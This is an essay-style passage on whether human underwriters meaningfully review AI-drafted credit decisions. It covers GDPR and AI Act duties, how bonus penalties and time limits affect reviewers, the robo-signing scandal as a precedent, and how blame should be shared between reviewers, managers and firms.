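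Experienced people believe these conditions matter, but the study didn't measure whether the conditions lead to better decisions. Staff who value their own expertise may overstate its importance. The traffic-light systems were also much simpler than a language model that writes a memo. Someone reviewing such a memo probably needs an even better understanding of the system, because she can't look up the rule that produced the memo's conclusion.

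Züger and colleagues do not list time per file, workload or fatigue among the factors they found, though they mention the last two when they discuss earlier research. Time per file may have come up less because many of these loans never reached an analyst.

### Three reviewers who may not count

Three hypothetical underwriters review AI-drafted decisions. The first approves every draft. The second may override the AI, but her employer penalises her when she does. The third has full authority but only two minutes per file.

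| Reviewer | Is the decision still automated under the GDPR? | What the AI Act would add from December 2027 | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | Probably, if she never influences the result | A way to override, which she may never use | Results on seeded errors |
| Penalised for overrides | Arguably, because she has authority mainly on paper | A duty to give overseers authority | How her pay treats overrides and wrong sign-offs |
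| Two minutes per file | Unclear | "Necessary support", but no minimum time | Time spent, compared with the time a check takes |

Approving every draft doesn't prove that the first underwriter is careless. Suppose 3% of drafts are wrong and she notices 41% of those, the rate that managers achieved in Wiles and colleagues' experiment. She would override about one draft in 80. The chance that she overrode none would be 29% for her first 100 drafts, but only about 0.2% for 500. A long record without overrides is therefore strong evidence of carelessness, unless the drafts are much better than the bank thinks. Testing her with seeded errors would be quicker and fairer.

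The second underwriter's problem is easy to miss because the bank may intend only to hold her accountable for bad loans, not to punish overrides. Suppose she loses €500 of her bonus whenever a loan she approved against the AI's advice defaults, and nothing when she confirms a wrong refusal. Even if she is 95% sure that an applicant will repay, overriding costs her €25 on average and agreeing costs her nothing. The penalty falls only on disagreement because the bank sees the defaults but usually never learns about the wrong refusals. To correct this, the bank could have another underwriter check a random sample of the refusals she confirmed and count clear mistakes against her too.

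Review can still be meaningful when bad decisions carry a penalty. At the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied, officers showed less favouritism once the company held them responsible for defaults. The important question is whether reviewers face the same consequences for agreeing with a bad draft as for making a bad override.

Lijo's model of checking gives a rough estimate of how many errors the third underwriter can find in two minutes. If finding an error takes her five minutes on average, she will find about 33% of them. If it takes an hour, as it might when she has to rebuild the argument of a credit memo, she will find about 3%. Two minutes could therefore be enough for a meaningful review of a ledger entry but not of a memo. A single legal minimum review time for all drafts would make little sense, but a regulator could ask a bank to show that its reviewers' caseload leaves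 them enough time to find the errors they are supposed to catch.

### A finance scandal about signatures

American mortgage lenders got into serious trouble over nominal review before language models existed. In many states, a lender that wants to repossess a house through the courts must file a sworn statement about the debt from someone with personal knowledge of the records. In 2010 it emerged that employees were signing these statements in bulk without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. One GMAC Mortgage employee testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one for every minute he worked.

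In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. That amount covered other abuses as well as the signatures.

Robo-signing was so hard to defend because the employees had sworn to something false. An underwriter who signs off an AI draft usually makes no statement about what she read. A bank could ask her to certify that she had compared the income figure with the payslips, which would make it easier to prove that she had skipped the check, but also easier to blame her.

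### Who should take the blame?

Züger and colleagues argue that reviewers should not be held liable unless they can influence the outcome. They draw on legal scholars, including Rebecca Crootof and Ben Wagner, who warn that firms may put people into automated processes to absorb liability. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

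Managers choose the AI system, the number of files per day and the bonus scheme, while the underwriter controls only her own reading of each file, and perhaps not even that if she has two minutes to do it. But her signature is the last human act before the harm, so it is the easiest one to trace. If the bank can discipline her and close the complaint, it has less reason to fix the system, and the next underwriter will make the same mistake.

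Someone has to be responsible for the decision, or the applicant will have no one to hold to account. The software company can blame the bank's data, the bank can blame the software, and both can point out that a person signed. OQ had a similar problem when SCHUFA told her that its customers made the decisions. Reviewers may also take less care if no employee is responsible. In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some managers took less responsibility on themselves when the AI was called an employee.

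These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the person who provides redress doesn't have to be the one who takes the blame. The man with the kitchen loan needs someone who will listen to him, look at his contracts and change the decision. That person needs authority and time but doesn't have to be at fault. If he is owed anything, the bank can pay. The laws described above mostly work this way. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive place their duties on the firm, and FINRA leaves final responsibility for supervision with the firm, although FINRA can also punish individual supervisors.

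Blame should go to whoever could have prevented the mistake. That may be the underwriter, if she had time to read the contracts and ignored them, or if she refused the loan because of a grudge. If she had only two minutes and a summary, it is more likely the manager who set the quota. The American guidance on models recommends that banks specify who is responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model. British financial regulators go further and can take action against a named senior manager if the firm breaks the rules in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

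A senior manager could still try to pass the blame down by arguing that human review was her reasonable step. Regulators shouldn't accept that without evidence that the review worked. They could ask her what share of deliberately planted errors the bank's reviewers caught, how long reviewers had for each file, and what happened to the last few people who disagreed with the AI.
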